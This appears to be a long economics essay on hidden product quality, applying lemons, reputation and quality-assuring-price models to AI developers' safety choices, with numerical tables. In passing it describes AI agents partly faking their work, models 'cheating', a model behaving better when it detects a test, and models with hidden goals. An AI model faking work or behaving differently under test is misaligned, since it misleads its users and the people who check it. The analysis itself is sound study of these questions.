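Trout disagrees with Askell and colleagues less than first appears, because Trout describes frequent failures, while Askell and colleagues are mostly concerned with harms that a customer would not meet until it was too late. Trout's argument about frequent failures holds only if customers can notice them. An airline finds out that its chatbot has promised a nonexistent refund when a customer complains, but work that an agent has partly faked may look perfectly good. Such cheating is common in several widely available models and costs customers money, but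 it took an audit of individual runs to show how common it was.

The 2019 view also holds only in part. Buyers no longer have to judge a model themselves, since Gray Swan alone offers 78 free reports on individual models. Most public data on model safety still come from the developers, as InternetUA notes, and buyers may not act on it. But a large company choosing an agent in December 2026 can know a good deal more about its everyday behavior than Askell and colleagues thought likely.

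The running example shows why the worst harms are different. The safe version is worth 10 more to a buyer than the basic one. Suppose that this 10 consists entirely of accidents avoided, and that the firm has 10,000 buyers. Very different accidents give the same 10:

| Chance that the basic version harms a given buyer in one period | Loss per accident | Expected loss per buyer | Chance that at least one of 10,000 buyers has an accident | Clean trials needed to rule out this rate |
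|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 | Practically 100% | About 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | More than 99.9% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10 | About 1% | About 3 million |

A firm that promises the safe version and secretly supplies the basic one saves 4 a unit, or 40,000 per period, in every row. If the accidents are small and common, customers will expose it almost at once. If they are rare and enormous, an accident will expose it in about one period out of 100, so φ is about 1% unless somebody finds the fault in another way. Testers could find it by looking inside the model or searching for the conditions that trigger it, but the success rates of these methods vary the most, and customers cannot use them. The probability of detection is therefore lowest for the most serious harms. A catastrophe would be obvious, but by then the firm might have sold the basic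 version for many years, and the loss might be far larger than anything it could pay.

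## Hidden quality in a single sale

When faults are rare, a firm that promises the safe version and supplies the basic one may go undetected for years. In the simplest case, each buyer buys once and nobody ever learns which version the firm supplied, so the risk of exposure, φ, is zero. The outcome then depends on whether the problem is moral hazard, where a firm can secretly choose its quality, or adverse selection, where firms differ in quality that they cannot change and buyers cannot tell them apart.

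### When the firm chooses in secret

The firm sets a price and promises the safe version, buyers decide whether to pay, and the firm then chooses which version to supply. Supplying the basic version saves it 4 at any price, so neither a high price nor a promise affects its choice. Buyers therefore expect the basic version and pay at most 15.

| | Buyers see the version | The firm chooses in secret |
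|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Safe version at 25; firm gains 11, buyer 0 | Basic version at 15; firm gains 5, buyer 0 |
| Competition | Safe version at 14; firm gains 0, buyer 11 | Basic version at 10; firm gains 0, buyer 5 |

Each sale creates 5 of value over cost instead of 11, so 6 is lost under either market structure. Safety is lower than when buyers see quality, but in both cases the number of firms affects who gets the surplus and not the level of safety.

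The monopolist bears the whole loss, even though only it knows the product's quality. It would pay up to 6 a unit for a way to commit to selling the safe version. A competing firm would want one too. Buyers gain 5 from the basic version at a price of 10, so if one firm could prove that its product was safe, it could charge up to 20 and earn 6 a unit until its rivals could prove the same. Repeated sales can sometimes make the commitment credible, because a firm that cheats then has future profits to lose.

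Some buyers receive an imperfect signal of quality before they pay. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) studies this case when sellers choose quality in secret and the price is fixed. The running example can illustrate the result if the price is fixed at 25 and the buyer has an audit that flags 75% of basic products and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the buyer ignores the audit, the firm supplies the basic version, which earns it 15 rather than 11. If the buyer refuses everything the audit flags, the safe version earns the firm 11 × 0.9 = 9.9 on average and the basic one 15 × 0.25 = 3.75, so the firm supplies the safe version.

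When the firm supplies only safe products, every flag is a false alarm, and the buyer knows it. But if the buyer stopped refusing flagged products, the firm would have no reason to supply safe ones. At a price of 25, the buyer loses nothing by refusing, since the safe version is worth exactly 25. The buyer has to refuse at least 40% or so of flagged products, so about 4% of sales fall through even though every product is safe. This is Wolitzky's point that buyers can never trust a lone seller enough to buy every time.

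A second seller solves this. The buyer can now always buy, choosing whichever product does better in the audit and tossing a coin if they tie. If one firm switches to the basic version, its share of sales falls from 50% to 17.5%, and its expected profit falls from 5.5 to about 2.6. Competition makes cheating less profitable, so buyers can be less suspicious, which Wolitzky calls the trust effect.

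But the effect needs an informative audit. If the audit catches only 13% of basic products, the success rate of single AI-run investigations in the experiment by Bricken and colleagues, the firm earns about 13 by cheating and 9.9 by being honest, so nobody buys at 25. In Wolitzky's model, adding sellers does not help when the signals are this poor. The effect also needs a fixed price, as when a client has a set budget. If rivals can cut the price to 14, the safe version earns nothing, and a firm has no profit to lose by failing an audit.

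### When sellers differ and cannot change

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, considered sellers who know the quality of what they have but did not choose it, such as owners of used cars. People buy a new car without knowing whether it is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad one. After driving it for a while, they know much more about its quality than someone buying it from them would. Good and bad used cars must sell at the same price because buyers cannot tell them apart. That price suits owners of lemons but is less than a good car is worth, so owners of good cars tend to keep them.

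*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' paper on the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, simplifies his argument to a market with two qualities of product, good and bad. Buyers will pay no more than the value of the average product on sale. If that is less than a good product is worth to its seller, the sellers of good products leave and only bad products ("lemons") remain.

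In the running example, suppose each seller has one product, either safe or basic, and there are enough buyers to bid the price up to the average value of the products. If a share s of the products is safe, the price is 15 + 10s. When the safe version costs 14, safe sellers never leave, because buyers pay 15 even if they expect every product to be basic. Hidden choice, by contrast, removes the safe version even at that cost. Now suppose the safe version costs 18. It still creates more value than the basic one, 7 against 5, but safe sellers stay only if the price is at least 18. This requires at least 30% of products to be safe and buyers to believe it. If 40% are safe, the price is 19, and safe sellers earn 1 while basic sellers earn 9. If 25% are safe, the price is 17.5, so the safe sellers leave and the price drops to 15.

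Safe sellers all leave together when they have the same cost, but if their costs differ, each exit causes the next. For example, a market might have 100 sellers, 50 with the basic version and 50 with the safe version. The safe version costs 17 for ten sellers, 18 for another ten, and so on up to 21.

| Safe sellers in the market | Share of all products | What buyers pay | Highest cost among safe sellers |
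|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 20.00 | 21 |
| 40 | 44% | 19.44 | 20 |
| 30 | 38% | 18.75 | 19 |
| 20 | 29% | 17.86 | 18 |
| 10 | 17% | 16.67 | 17 |
| 0 | 0% | 15.00 | |

At first, only ten sellers would lose money. Once they leave, the average product is worse, so buyers pay less and the next ten can't cover their costs either. Eventually all 50 leave, although each had a product worth at least 4 more than it cost. The market loses 300 of the 550 in value it could have created.

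Akerlof showed that this process can destroy a market. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that owners value a car at its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 want to sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. The same happens at every price, because the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

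Changing the price doesn't repair such a market, since the price also determines who takes part. Akerlof's example is medical insurance for people over 65. An insurer that raises its premium loses its healthiest customers first, so its remaining customers cost more and the premium has to rise again. In a 1956 American survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. This fits the argument but does not establish it. Most cover came through group insurance, which generally required people to be well enough to work, and that could explain much of the drop.

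Akerlof also pointed out that when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group. If one of 100 sellers switched from basic to safe, the average product would be worth 0.10 more. All 100 sellers together would gain 10, but the one that switched would gain only 0.10 and pay at least 4 more. An AI developer would be in this position if customers thought of "AI" as one product with one level of safety.

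The damage is also hard to see, because after the collapse buyers pay 15 for a product worth 15 and nobody is being cheated. Akerlof therefore counted the honest business driven out of the market as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with what cheated buyers lose. Complaints and lawsuits would record only the buyers' losses.

A monopolist whose quality is given may not want buyers to learn it. Laffont and Maskin (1987), in *Monopoly with Asymmetric Information about Quality*, assume that even the best good costs its seller less than the worst is worth to buyers, as with the safe version at 14, so the seller never leaves the market. They look for the pricing policy a seller would prefer before learning its product's quality. If better goods create at least as much gain from trade as worse ones, the seller does best with a single price that reveals nothing about quality. Showing high quality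 through a high price would mean selling less when its product is best. A regulator who also cannot see quality can do no better than to require the same quantity at every quality.

### Buyers who believe what they hear

These collapses happen because buyers are suspicious. If they believed every claim, the market would not shrink. A monopolist would say that its product is safe, supply the basic version and charge 25. It would earn 15 and each buyer would lose 10, so the sale would still create only 5 of value over cost, the same as with suspicious buyers. Trust would not bring back the missing 6, and would only transfer 10 from each buyer to the firm.

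Competition lowers the price that trusting buyers pay but does not improve the product they get. If several firms all claim to be safe and buyers believe them all, buyers choose the cheapest. The price falls to 10, which no seller of the safe version can match. Trusting buyers then gain 5, as suspicious buyers would, but think they have gained 15. A hospital that believed a chatbot's safety claim might use it for work it would never give to the basic version, and so could end up worse off than a suspicious buyer who paid the same price.

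If some buyers are trusting and others suspicious, the monopolist can charge 15 and sell to everybody, or charge 25 and sell only to the trusting. The higher price is more profitable when more than a third of buyers are trusting, since it earns a profit of 15 on each trusting buyer instead of 5 on every buyer. In that case, the suspicious buyers go without.

With hidden types, buyers' trust can increase the total value that the market creates. Armstrong (2014), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, notes that naive buyers may keep a lemons market open when shrewder buyers would not, and may pay more than the goods are worth. Suppose that 20 of 100 sellers have the safe version, at a cost of 18. If buyers are suspicious, those 20 leave and the other 80 create 400 of value over cost. If buyers believe every seller and pay 25, all 100 stay and the total rises to 540, but the buyers lose 800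 between them.

### When some buyers can tell

Most real markets contain a few people who know what they are looking at. Suppose that a firm sells one version at one price p, between 15 and 25, that all buyers have the same tastes, and that a share σ of them can see the quality. The safe version earns p − 14 on every buyer. The basic version earns p − 10, but only on the 1 − σ who cannot see what it is. The firm supplies the safe version if

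p − 14 ≥ (1 − σ)(p − 10), or σ ≥ 4/(p − 10).

At a price of 25, the firm has no reason to cheat if at least 27% of buyers are informed. The required share rises to 40% at a price of 20 and 67% at 16. Informed buyers protect the rest because the firm cannot cheat uninformed buyers without losing the informed ones, and a higher price means it loses more on each lost sale. If fewer than 27% are informed, the firm would be tempted to cheat at a price of 25. Uninformed buyers who work this out will not all buy at that price, so the firm loses sales.

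Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Monopoly provision of product quality with uninformed buyers*, found that a monopolist does not try to take advantage of uninformed buyers when all buyers have the same taste for quality. The running example suggests that this is because buyers who reason correctly pay only for what they expect to get, so the firm cannot make money by disappointing them.

The result changes when buyers' tastes differ. The monopolist may then gain by randomising quality, so that some units turn out better than others. In Mussa and Rosen's model of a product line, the firm makes its cheap version worse so that keen buyers won't switch to it. An unpredictable cheap version can serve the same purpose if keen buyers dislike risk more than the others do, but only if buyers cannot inspect the units first and pick out the good ones. Cooper and Ross found that the profitability of randomising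 depends on how risk-averse the different buyers are and on how steeply the cost of quality rises. If quality q costs q²/2, for instance, an even mixture of 4s and 6s costs 13 on average, while a steady 5 costs 12.5. They saw the gain from randomising as a possible benefit of imperfect quality control. For a safety property, it would mean that erratic quality can be a deliberate choice.

Informed buyers protect others only if the firm has to treat everyone alike. The later version of *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong 2015) shows this for prices. If sellers can charge the two groups separately, for example online and in shops, competition drives the price for informed buyers down to cost, while the uninformed pay the monopoly price. The share of informed buyers then affects neither price. The same should hold for quality. A developer that could recognise expert customers could give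 them a carefully tested model with close monitoring and give everyone else a basic one. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would have a similar effect without the developer planning it, since the people who test it would see a better product than the people who rely on their tests.

Sometimes informed customers even gain from other people's ignorance. Armstrong's examples include products with expensive extras, such as a hotel minibar. Guests who overlook the charges subsidize a low room rate for everyone, so careful guests have no reason to complain on the others' behalf.

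Such protection also discourages people from becoming informed. In the running example at a price of 25, informed and uninformed buyers both gain nothing, so nobody would pay even a small amount to test the product. At lower prices, a buyer can avoid paying for a test by relying on other people's. Armstrong finds that too few consumers inform themselves in markets where the informed protect the rest.

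Results are less settled under competition. Cooper and Ross (1984), in *Prices, Product Qualities and Asymmetric Information*, showed that an equilibrium may not exist when firms are perfectly competitive and only some buyers are informed. When one does exist, how much prices reveal about quality depends on firms' cost curves and the proportion of informed buyers. *Competitive Price and Quality Under Asymmetric Information* models a market in which some buyers know every seller's price and quality, while the others know neither but can search. Price and quality are generally more closely related when buyers are better informed, and if very few are informed, the more expensive products can be the worse ones. The paper's review of earlier empirical studies strongly supports this pattern.

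### An experiment with AI lemons

The theory assumes that buyers estimate average quality correctly and act on the estimate. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* tested that assumption on 330 people recruited online. Each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on loan applications and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 US cents.

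The good systems were right 90% of the time and the lemons 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, which would earn 16.5 coins per decision. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Participants did not know how many, but they learned after every decision whether the answer was correct. The researchers refreshed the pool each time, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it.

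Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. A smaller group of 30, facing nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good one with certainty.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Expected coins from a random system | Expected coins from a system with a high score | Measured gain from the label, per ten decisions |
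|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.3 | 24.2 | 36 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 24 |
| 9 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 8 (not significant) |

When people saw only the systems' names, they should have used AI freely if three systems were lemons and avoided it if six or nine were. They used AI less as lemons became more common, but the drop was far too small. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and 30 rounds of feedback hardly corrected this. Labels helped people choose better systems but didn't change how often they used AI. Even the group that could identify the good system handed over only 57.7% of its decisions, which cost each person 147 coins on average.

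Buyers like these fall between Akerlof's suspicious buyers and the trusting ones. If 10% of products are safe and buyers think 30% are, they pay 18 for something worth 16 on average. Safe sellers with a cost of 18 then break even and stay in business, and basic sellers make large profits. If 70% are safe and buyers think 50% are, they pay 20 instead of 22, and safe sellers with costs between 20 and 22 leave the market when they should have stayed.

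That extension is a guess, because the experiment had no real sellers. Prices were fixed, lemons could not improve or disappear, and no good system could leave, so it tested how buyers respond to hidden quality, not whether the market unravels. The stakes were also small. The most important difference for AI safety is that a lemon was a system that gave wrong answers, and participants found out about each answer immediately. The paper leaves robustness and alignment out of its definition of quality, and suggests that if safety were the hidden quality, people might underestimate the risks even with full disclosure. Participants learned little from getting accurate feedback 30 times, and a buyer may never find out that a model has a hidden goal.

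## Reputation and the price that sustains hidden quality

A firm that cheats its customers could lose their future business. Economists have worked out how much that business must be worth to keep a firm honest. The amount depends on the price, how far ahead the firm looks, and how soon buyers discover the quality of what they bought.

### What a dishonest firm stands to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, set out the basic argument. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that buyers know which firm they bought from, learn a product's quality by using it, and tell one another at no cost. If a firm cheats one customer, all buyers therefore know by the next period.

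Even buyers this well informed can't keep a firm honest at the competitive price. At 14 a firm earns nothing on the safe version, so it can cheat once, gain 4 a unit and lose nothing by leaving the market. Buyers have to pay enough above cost that the firm wants to keep them. Suppose an honest firm earns m a unit in every period. At a discount rate of 0.1, the profits from next period onwards are worth m/0.1, or 10m. The firm stays honest if 10m is at least 4, so m must be at least 0.4 and the price at least 14.4. Economists call this minimum the quality-assuring price. Klein and Leffler compare the premium above cost, here 0.4, to protection money.

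Buyers also have to enforce this price themselves, by distrusting lower offers. If a firm offered the safe version at 14.1, a buyer who knew the firm's costs would see that it would earn more by cheating and would expect the basic version.

Buyers can reason this way only if they know the firm's costs, as Rasmusen and Perri (2001) point out in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*. Suppose one firm is worse at safety and spends 16 on the safe version. It saves 6 by cheating, so it stays honest only if the price is at least 16.6. A buyer who thinks the firm is as efficient as its rivals and pays it 14.4 gets the basic version. Distrust can also be self-fulfilling. If buyers believe that any new firm will sell low quality, they won't pay more than the low-quality price, so the firm has no future profits to lose and would cheat.

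Reputation also sustains quality only if nobody knows when the firm will close. If everyone knows that a firm will close after its tenth period, it will cheat in the tenth, when it has no later sales to protect. Buyers expect this and pay only for the basic version in that period, so the firm has nothing to protect in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler found that trust can survive if firms close eventually but nobody knows when.

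An extra 0.4 a unit should attract new firms, but they can't win customers by charging less, because buyers wouldn't believe their promise of quality. Klein and Leffler expected firms to compete instead by spending on things that lose their value along with the firm's good name, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop, until the spending uses up the profit. Equipment that is hard to resell has a similar effect, since a firm that loses its customers also loses part of what it paid for the equipment. Rasmusen and Perri objected that the spending on signs doesn't follow from the model. If buyers already know a firm's costs, they learn nothing from its sign, so the sign wins the firm no customers.

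### Reputation as an investment

In Klein and Leffler's model, firms can change quality every period, but many firms fix a product's quality when they design it. Shapiro (1982) studied this case in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*. If a seller sets quality once, and buyers come to expect the quality they actually get, the seller will choose a lower quality than if buyers could see it before buying.

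A firm offers lower quality when buyers are slow to notice it, because the firm pays for higher quality from the first unit but can charge for it only once buyers notice. Suppose a buyer values quality q at 10q and a unit of that quality costs q²/2. If buyers see quality immediately, a monopolist raises it to 10, where a little more would cost as much as buyers would pay for it. If buyers notice one period late and the discount rate r is 0.1 per period, the reward is divided by 1.1 and the firm stops at about 9.1. If they notice ten periods late, the reward is divided by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and quality falls to about 3.9. In the running example, a monopolist that chooses its version permanently pays an extra 4 a unit for the better one from the start and charges an extra 10 once buyers have learned the truth. This is worthwhile if buyers take nine periods to learn, but not if they take ten.

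In the working-paper version, Shapiro (1980) considered the problem most severe for credence qualities and observed that most regulation of product attributes deals with them.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, studied competing firms that can change their quality over time and asked how a firm first earns a reputation. Buyers have no reason to trust a new firm, so it must start by selling the safe version at 10, the price of the basic one, and lose 4 on each unit. From the next period it charges 14.4 and earns 0.4 a unit, and at r = 0.1 this income is worth exactly the 4 it lost. The premium therefore discourages cheating and also repays the firm for its losses before buyers trusted it.

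An earlier version of this paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* by Shapiro (1980), points out that such a firm can look like a monopolist to anyone who does not count its reputation as an asset. It also shows that slower learning by buyers has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If buyers notice the true quality only with some probability in each period, the firm needs a premium based on the discount rate r divided by that probability. Shapiro gives a safety feature as an example of something buyers may fail to notice even after purchase.

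### When exposure is a matter of chance

In Orosel and Zauner's model, buyers never learn quality through use, so a cheating firm's only risk is exposure, which has probability φ in each period and forces the firm out of the market. The model also assumes that buyers trust any firm that would gain nothing by cheating them. This makes a reputation as easy as possible to acquire, so firms in real markets may need a higher price than the model implies.

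The price follows from comparing one period's gain with the expected loss. Let c be the cost of the safe version, p its price, and s the cost that a firm saves by supplying the basic version. An honest firm earns p − c a unit in every period, and its profits from next period onwards are worth (p − c)/r. By cheating now, it saves s but loses those future profits with probability φ. Honesty pays if φ(p − c)/r is at least s, which gives

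p ≥ c + (r/φ) · s.

A firm that considers cheating for several periods, or forever, faces the same condition, because its choice is the same in each period.

In the running example, c is 14 and s is 4:

| Chance of exposure per period (φ) | Average time until exposure | Price needed at r = 0.1 | Price needed at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 period | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| 0.2 | 5 periods | 16 | 20 |
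| 0.1 | 10 periods | 18 | 26 |
| 0.067 | 15 periods | 20 | 32 |
| 0.02 | 50 periods | 34 | 74 |

Anyone can buy the basic version at 10 and gain 5 from it. The safe version is worth 25, so nobody will pay more than 20 for it. At r = 0.1, the price needed to keep a firm honest reaches 20 when φ is about 0.067. If φ is any lower, that price is more than buyers will pay, and only the basic version remains on sale. At r = 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.2. The safe version can stay on sale only if φ is at least 4r/6, where 4 is the cost saved by cheating and 6 is the net gain from the safe version.

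As long as φ stays above the threshold, the premium moves money from buyers to firms without reducing total value. At a price of 18, the buyer gains 7 and the firm 4, the same total of 11 as when quality is visible. A planner who also could not see quality would have to allow the same price. When φ falls below the threshold, each sale creates 6 less value.

Every buyer in the example would choose the safe version if it sold at its cost of 14. Orosel and Zauner prove more generally that all buyers may prefer the highest quality at cost and still find only the lowest on sale. They also show that a firm can't sustain high quality by charging less than the required price now and earning more later. Suppose φ is 0.05, so that the required price is 22. A firm charging 20 earns 6 a unit, and its future profits at that price are worth 60. To stay honest it would need future profits worth 80, because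 5% of 80 is the 4 it could save by cutting quality. It would therefore have to earn more in later periods, but then it would face the same temptation and need still larger profits after that. Its profits would have to grow without limit, which is impossible because buyers' spending is limited.

A fine lowers the price needed to keep firms honest. If an exposed firm also pays a fine F on each unit it sold that period, the required price falls to c + r(s/φ − F), but not below cost. Even at φ = 0.02, a fine of 200 a unit would let firms sell the safe version at their cost of 14, while a smaller fine would reduce the premium but not remove it. A firm selling at cost makes no profit, however, so it would need other assets to pay the fine.

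Shapiro showed that a minimum quality standard also lowers the premium, because a firm saves less by cheating if the worst product it can sell is better. Suppose a rule bans the basic version, and the cheapest legal version costs 12 and is worth 20. At r = φ = 0.1, the price of the safe version then falls from 18 to 16. But buyers now have a better alternative, so the safe version still disappears when φ is below 0.067. In Shapiro's model, the best standard removes some products that some buyers would have preferred. Such a rule also needs a regulator who can catch violations more reliably than buyers can, because otherwise firms will go on selling the banned version.

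### Which qualities remain on sale

When buyers can see quality, firms offer different versions to suit different tastes and to avoid a price war. Firms have less need to differ to avoid a price war when quality is hidden. If r = φ = 0.1, two firms that both sell the safe version can't undercut each other down to 14, because buyers wouldn't believe that a firm charging less than 18 was selling the safe version, so both make a profit.

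Orosel and Zauner (2011), in *Quality Diversity and Prices in Markets for Experience Goods*, show that this can leave only the highest and lowest qualities on the market. It happens if buyers' willingness to pay rises at least in proportion to quality, when quality is measured by what it costs to make. We can see why by adding a middle version that costs 12 and is worth 20, halfway between the other two on both counts:

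| φ (with r = 0.1) | Buyer's gain from the basic version | Buyer's gain from the middle version | Buyer's gain from the safe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 − 10 = 5 | 20 − 14 = 6 | 25 − 18 = 7 |
| 0.05 | 15 − 10 = 5 | 20 − 16 = 4 | 25 − 22 = 3 |

At φ = 0.1, the safe version is best for both the buyer and the firm, which earns 4 on it and 2 on the middle version. At φ = 0.05, the buyer prefers the basic version. The middle version is never the best choice. But if it were worth 22, buyers would gain 6 from it at φ = 0.05, and a firm could sell it.

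This explains why Shapiro's model keeps a full range of qualities. In that model, each improvement costs more than the one before, so willingness to pay rises less than in proportion to cost. Most buyers choose a lower quality, but the middle of the range doesn't disappear. In the earlier example based on Mussa and Rosen's model, competitive firms whose quality buyers could observe sold qualities 10 and 8 to buyers with tastes 10 and 8. If quality is hidden and r/φ is 1, those buyers choose 5 and 4 under Shapiro's price schedule. A monopolist whose quality they could observe would sell them 10 and 6. The monopolist doesn't lower quality for the keenest buyers, but hidden quality lowers theirs the most because the premium grows with quality.

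Many firms may choose qualities at or near the maximum even when buyers' willingness to pay rises less than in proportion to cost. In one of Orosel and Zauner's examples, two thirds of the buyers who would consider more than the minimum quality want the maximum at its quality-assuring price. If that market has eight brands, at least six sell the maximum. Under fairly broad conditions, the prices of versions below the maximum also depend only on costs, r and φ, so if buyers start to value such a version more, firms sell more units of it at the same price.

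Orosel and Zauner give food and natural catastrophe insurance as examples. Shops sell ordinary and organic food but hardly anything in between. In 2006, American organic soybeans sold for $9.16 a bushel more than ordinary ones, although they cost at most about $6.20 more to grow. In catastrophe insurance, firms with over 90% of the business hold reserves and reinsurance well above both expected claims and regulatory requirements.

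Both cases fit the theory, but other explanations are possible. Organic labels depend on inspectors as well as the farmer's reputation, and a shortage of organic land could also raise prices. Insurance is perhaps the closer parallel to AI safety, because customers learn only after a disaster whether an insurer can pay. But regulators and rating agencies also examine insurers' accounts, so we can't attribute insurers' good behaviour to reputation alone.

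### Whether reputation can protect AI safety

Klein and Leffler wrote about products such as hamburgers and aspirin. AI developers differ from sellers of such products in several ways, and most of the differences make reputation less effective.

Developers replace their models often, so a reputation for safety has to belong to the developer and not to the model. If buyers judged each version separately, trust in a version with a known retirement date would unravel from its last period. A developer that fixes a model's safety at release also resembles Shapiro's firm that chooses quality once and for all. If buyers take three periods to learn how safe a model is and the developer withdraws it after four, the developer pays the extra 4 a unit in all four periods but collects the extra 10 in only one.

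Klein and Leffler thought that a firm with many products would be easier to trust, provided that customers who catch it selling one bad product stop buying all of them. But one developer's models can differ widely in how often they cheat, as Google's do, so buyers may reasonably doubt that a fault in one model is good evidence about the others.

Customers may also stay after an exposure. Orosel and Zauner's φ covers this case, since it can stand for the expected share of future profits that a cheating firm loses. If the chance of exposure is 20%, and an exposed developer loses 30% of its business, φ is 0.06. Even at r = 0.1, that is too low to keep the safe version on sale.

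A firm in a race may not expect to survive long enough to benefit from a good reputation. Suppose it has a 20% chance in each period of falling behind and losing its market, however honest it is. It then values future profits as if r were 0.375 instead of 0.1, and the threshold for φ rises from 0.067 to 0.25. A developer that expects the winner of the race to end ordinary competition is in nearly the same position as a firm that knows which period will be its last.

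Exposure also requires someone to trace the harm to its supplier. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, the lost sales fall on the whole industry. A firm with a tenth of the market might then bear only about a tenth of the loss it caused. This matters for AI because customers often use a product that one company has built on another's model.

Orosel and Zauner point out that a dealer who could pass off a fake also needs a premium to stay honest, and the same may be true of a company that builds apps on a developer's model. If r = φ = 0.1, a developer charges 18 for the safe model. An app company that buys it could save 8 by running a basic model for 10 instead, so it stays honest only if it charges 26. No buyer will pay that much, and the safe version disappears, although it would have survived if the developer had sold it directly.

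Software is also cheap to copy. Klein and Leffler doubted that reputation would work where a cheating firm can greatly expand its output at little cost. Their example is money, which costs almost nothing to produce and which governments usually supply. An AI developer might serve more customers if it skipped testing and monitoring that use staff time and computing power. In the running example at r = φ = 0.1, a firm that can sell 20% more units by cheating stays honest only at a price of 20, the most that buyers will pay. If it can double its sales by cheating, no price will keep it honest. A developer short of chips probably could not expand this much.

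In these models, a firm can lose at most its future profits, which limits what reputation can do about rare disasters. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million accident that costs 10 million, φ is about 1% if the firm has 10,000 buyers. If all of them pay 20, the firm earns 60,000 a period and its future is worth 600,000. Cheating saves it 40,000 a period but carries a 1% chance of losing that 600,000, an expected loss of 6,000. The size of the accident doesn't affect this comparison, because the firm loses the same future profits whether the accident costs 10 million or 100 million.

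If a catastrophe is the first sign that a firm has cheated, the harm happens before any customer can leave. In Orosel and Zauner's model, exposure usually means something like a failed test, after which the firm loses its customers but nobody else is hurt. They also assume that firms know the quality of what they sell. An AI developer may not know that its model has a dangerous fault. The threat of lost sales might make the developer look harder for faults, but it can't deter the developer from selling a model with a fault that nobody has found.

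An optimist about reputation could reply that leading developers have very large future profits at stake, and that safety may cost only a small part of them. Suppose a firm earns 6 a period on the safe version from each buyer and another 54 on its other products, and would lose all 60 if exposed. Under the formula, the threshold for φ then falls from 0.067 to about 0.007 at r = 0.1, so even a 1% chance of exposure is enough to keep the firm honest. Expected growth helps too, as Klein and Leffler note. If sales grow by 5% a period, the threshold for a single-product firm falls from 0.067 to about 0.032.

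The argument works best for an established firm that looks far ahead. If r is 0.3, the threshold for the firm with many products rises to 2%, so a 1% chance of exposure is no longer enough.

The reputation argument is also less convincing if the developer has yet to win the profits. At r = 0.1, an income of 60 a period is worth 600. Cheating saves 4 and, if φ is 1%, carries an expected loss of 6, so an established firm would stay honest. But if less safety work means an earlier release, and this raises the developer's chance of winning the 600 by one percentage point, cheating gains another 6. It then brings 10 for an expected loss of 6. Larger future profits would not help, because they would raise the gain and the loss equally. They favour safety only if cutting corners reduces the chance of keeping them by more than it raises the chance of winning them.

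## Hidden quality under monopoly, oligopoly and competition

The prospect of large future profits can give a monopolist a strong reason to keep its promises, but buyers who stop trusting it may have nowhere else to go, so it may keep much of its profit even after they catch it cheating. Rivals reduce both the profit an honest firm earns and the profit a firm keeps after it is caught. Economists disagree about the net effect, mostly because they make different assumptions about how buyers and rivals react.

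Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, puts the comparison in one line. A firm supplies high quality if the cost of doing so now is no more than the value of its future profits with a good name minus the value of its future profits without one. When exposure is uncertain, that difference counts only with probability φ. Suppose that cheating saves s a unit, that an honest firm earns m a unit in every period, and that an exposed firm earns f a unit on the same number of customers. The firm then stays honest if

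s ≤ φ · (m − f) / r.

The number of customers does not affect a firm's incentive to cheat, because a firm with twice as many customers saves twice as much by cheating and has twice as much to lose. Market structure therefore affects this incentive mainly through m and f, and sometimes through φ.

In the running example, a monopolist charges 25 for the safe version and earns 11 a unit. If exposure would end all its profit, it stays honest at r = 0.1 as long as φ is at least 0.036. But a monopolist that buyers no longer trust can usually still sell the basic version at 15 and earn 5 a unit. Exposure then costs it only 6 a unit, so φ has to be at least 0.067 for it to stay honest.

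| Seller | Profit per unit when honest | Profit per unit after exposure | φ needed at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist that exposure ruins | 11 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Monopolist that can still sell the basic version | 11 | 5 | 0.067 |
| Competing firm, price 20 | 6 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Competing firm, price 18 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Competing firm, price 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third rows agree because the safe version creates 6 more value a unit than the basic one, and a firm can lose no more than that in either case. After exposure, a monopolist keeps the 5 that the basic version creates, while a competing firm has to leave that 5 to the buyer from the start. Competing firms have the full 6 at stake only if the price stays at 20, and rivals may push it down.

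Customers' dependence on a monopolist doesn't change this by itself. If giving up the product would cost each customer 5, the monopolist could charge 30 for the safe version and 20 for the basic one, and its profits of 16 and 10 would still differ by 6. Punishment is weaker when customers cannot react. Suppose they learn of the cheating with five periods left on contracts at 25. The exposed firm can supply the basic version at 25 for all five periods, and the φ needed to keep it honest rises from 0.067 to about 0.18. With ten periods left, even certain exposure would not be enough.

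### Undercutting the quality-assuring price

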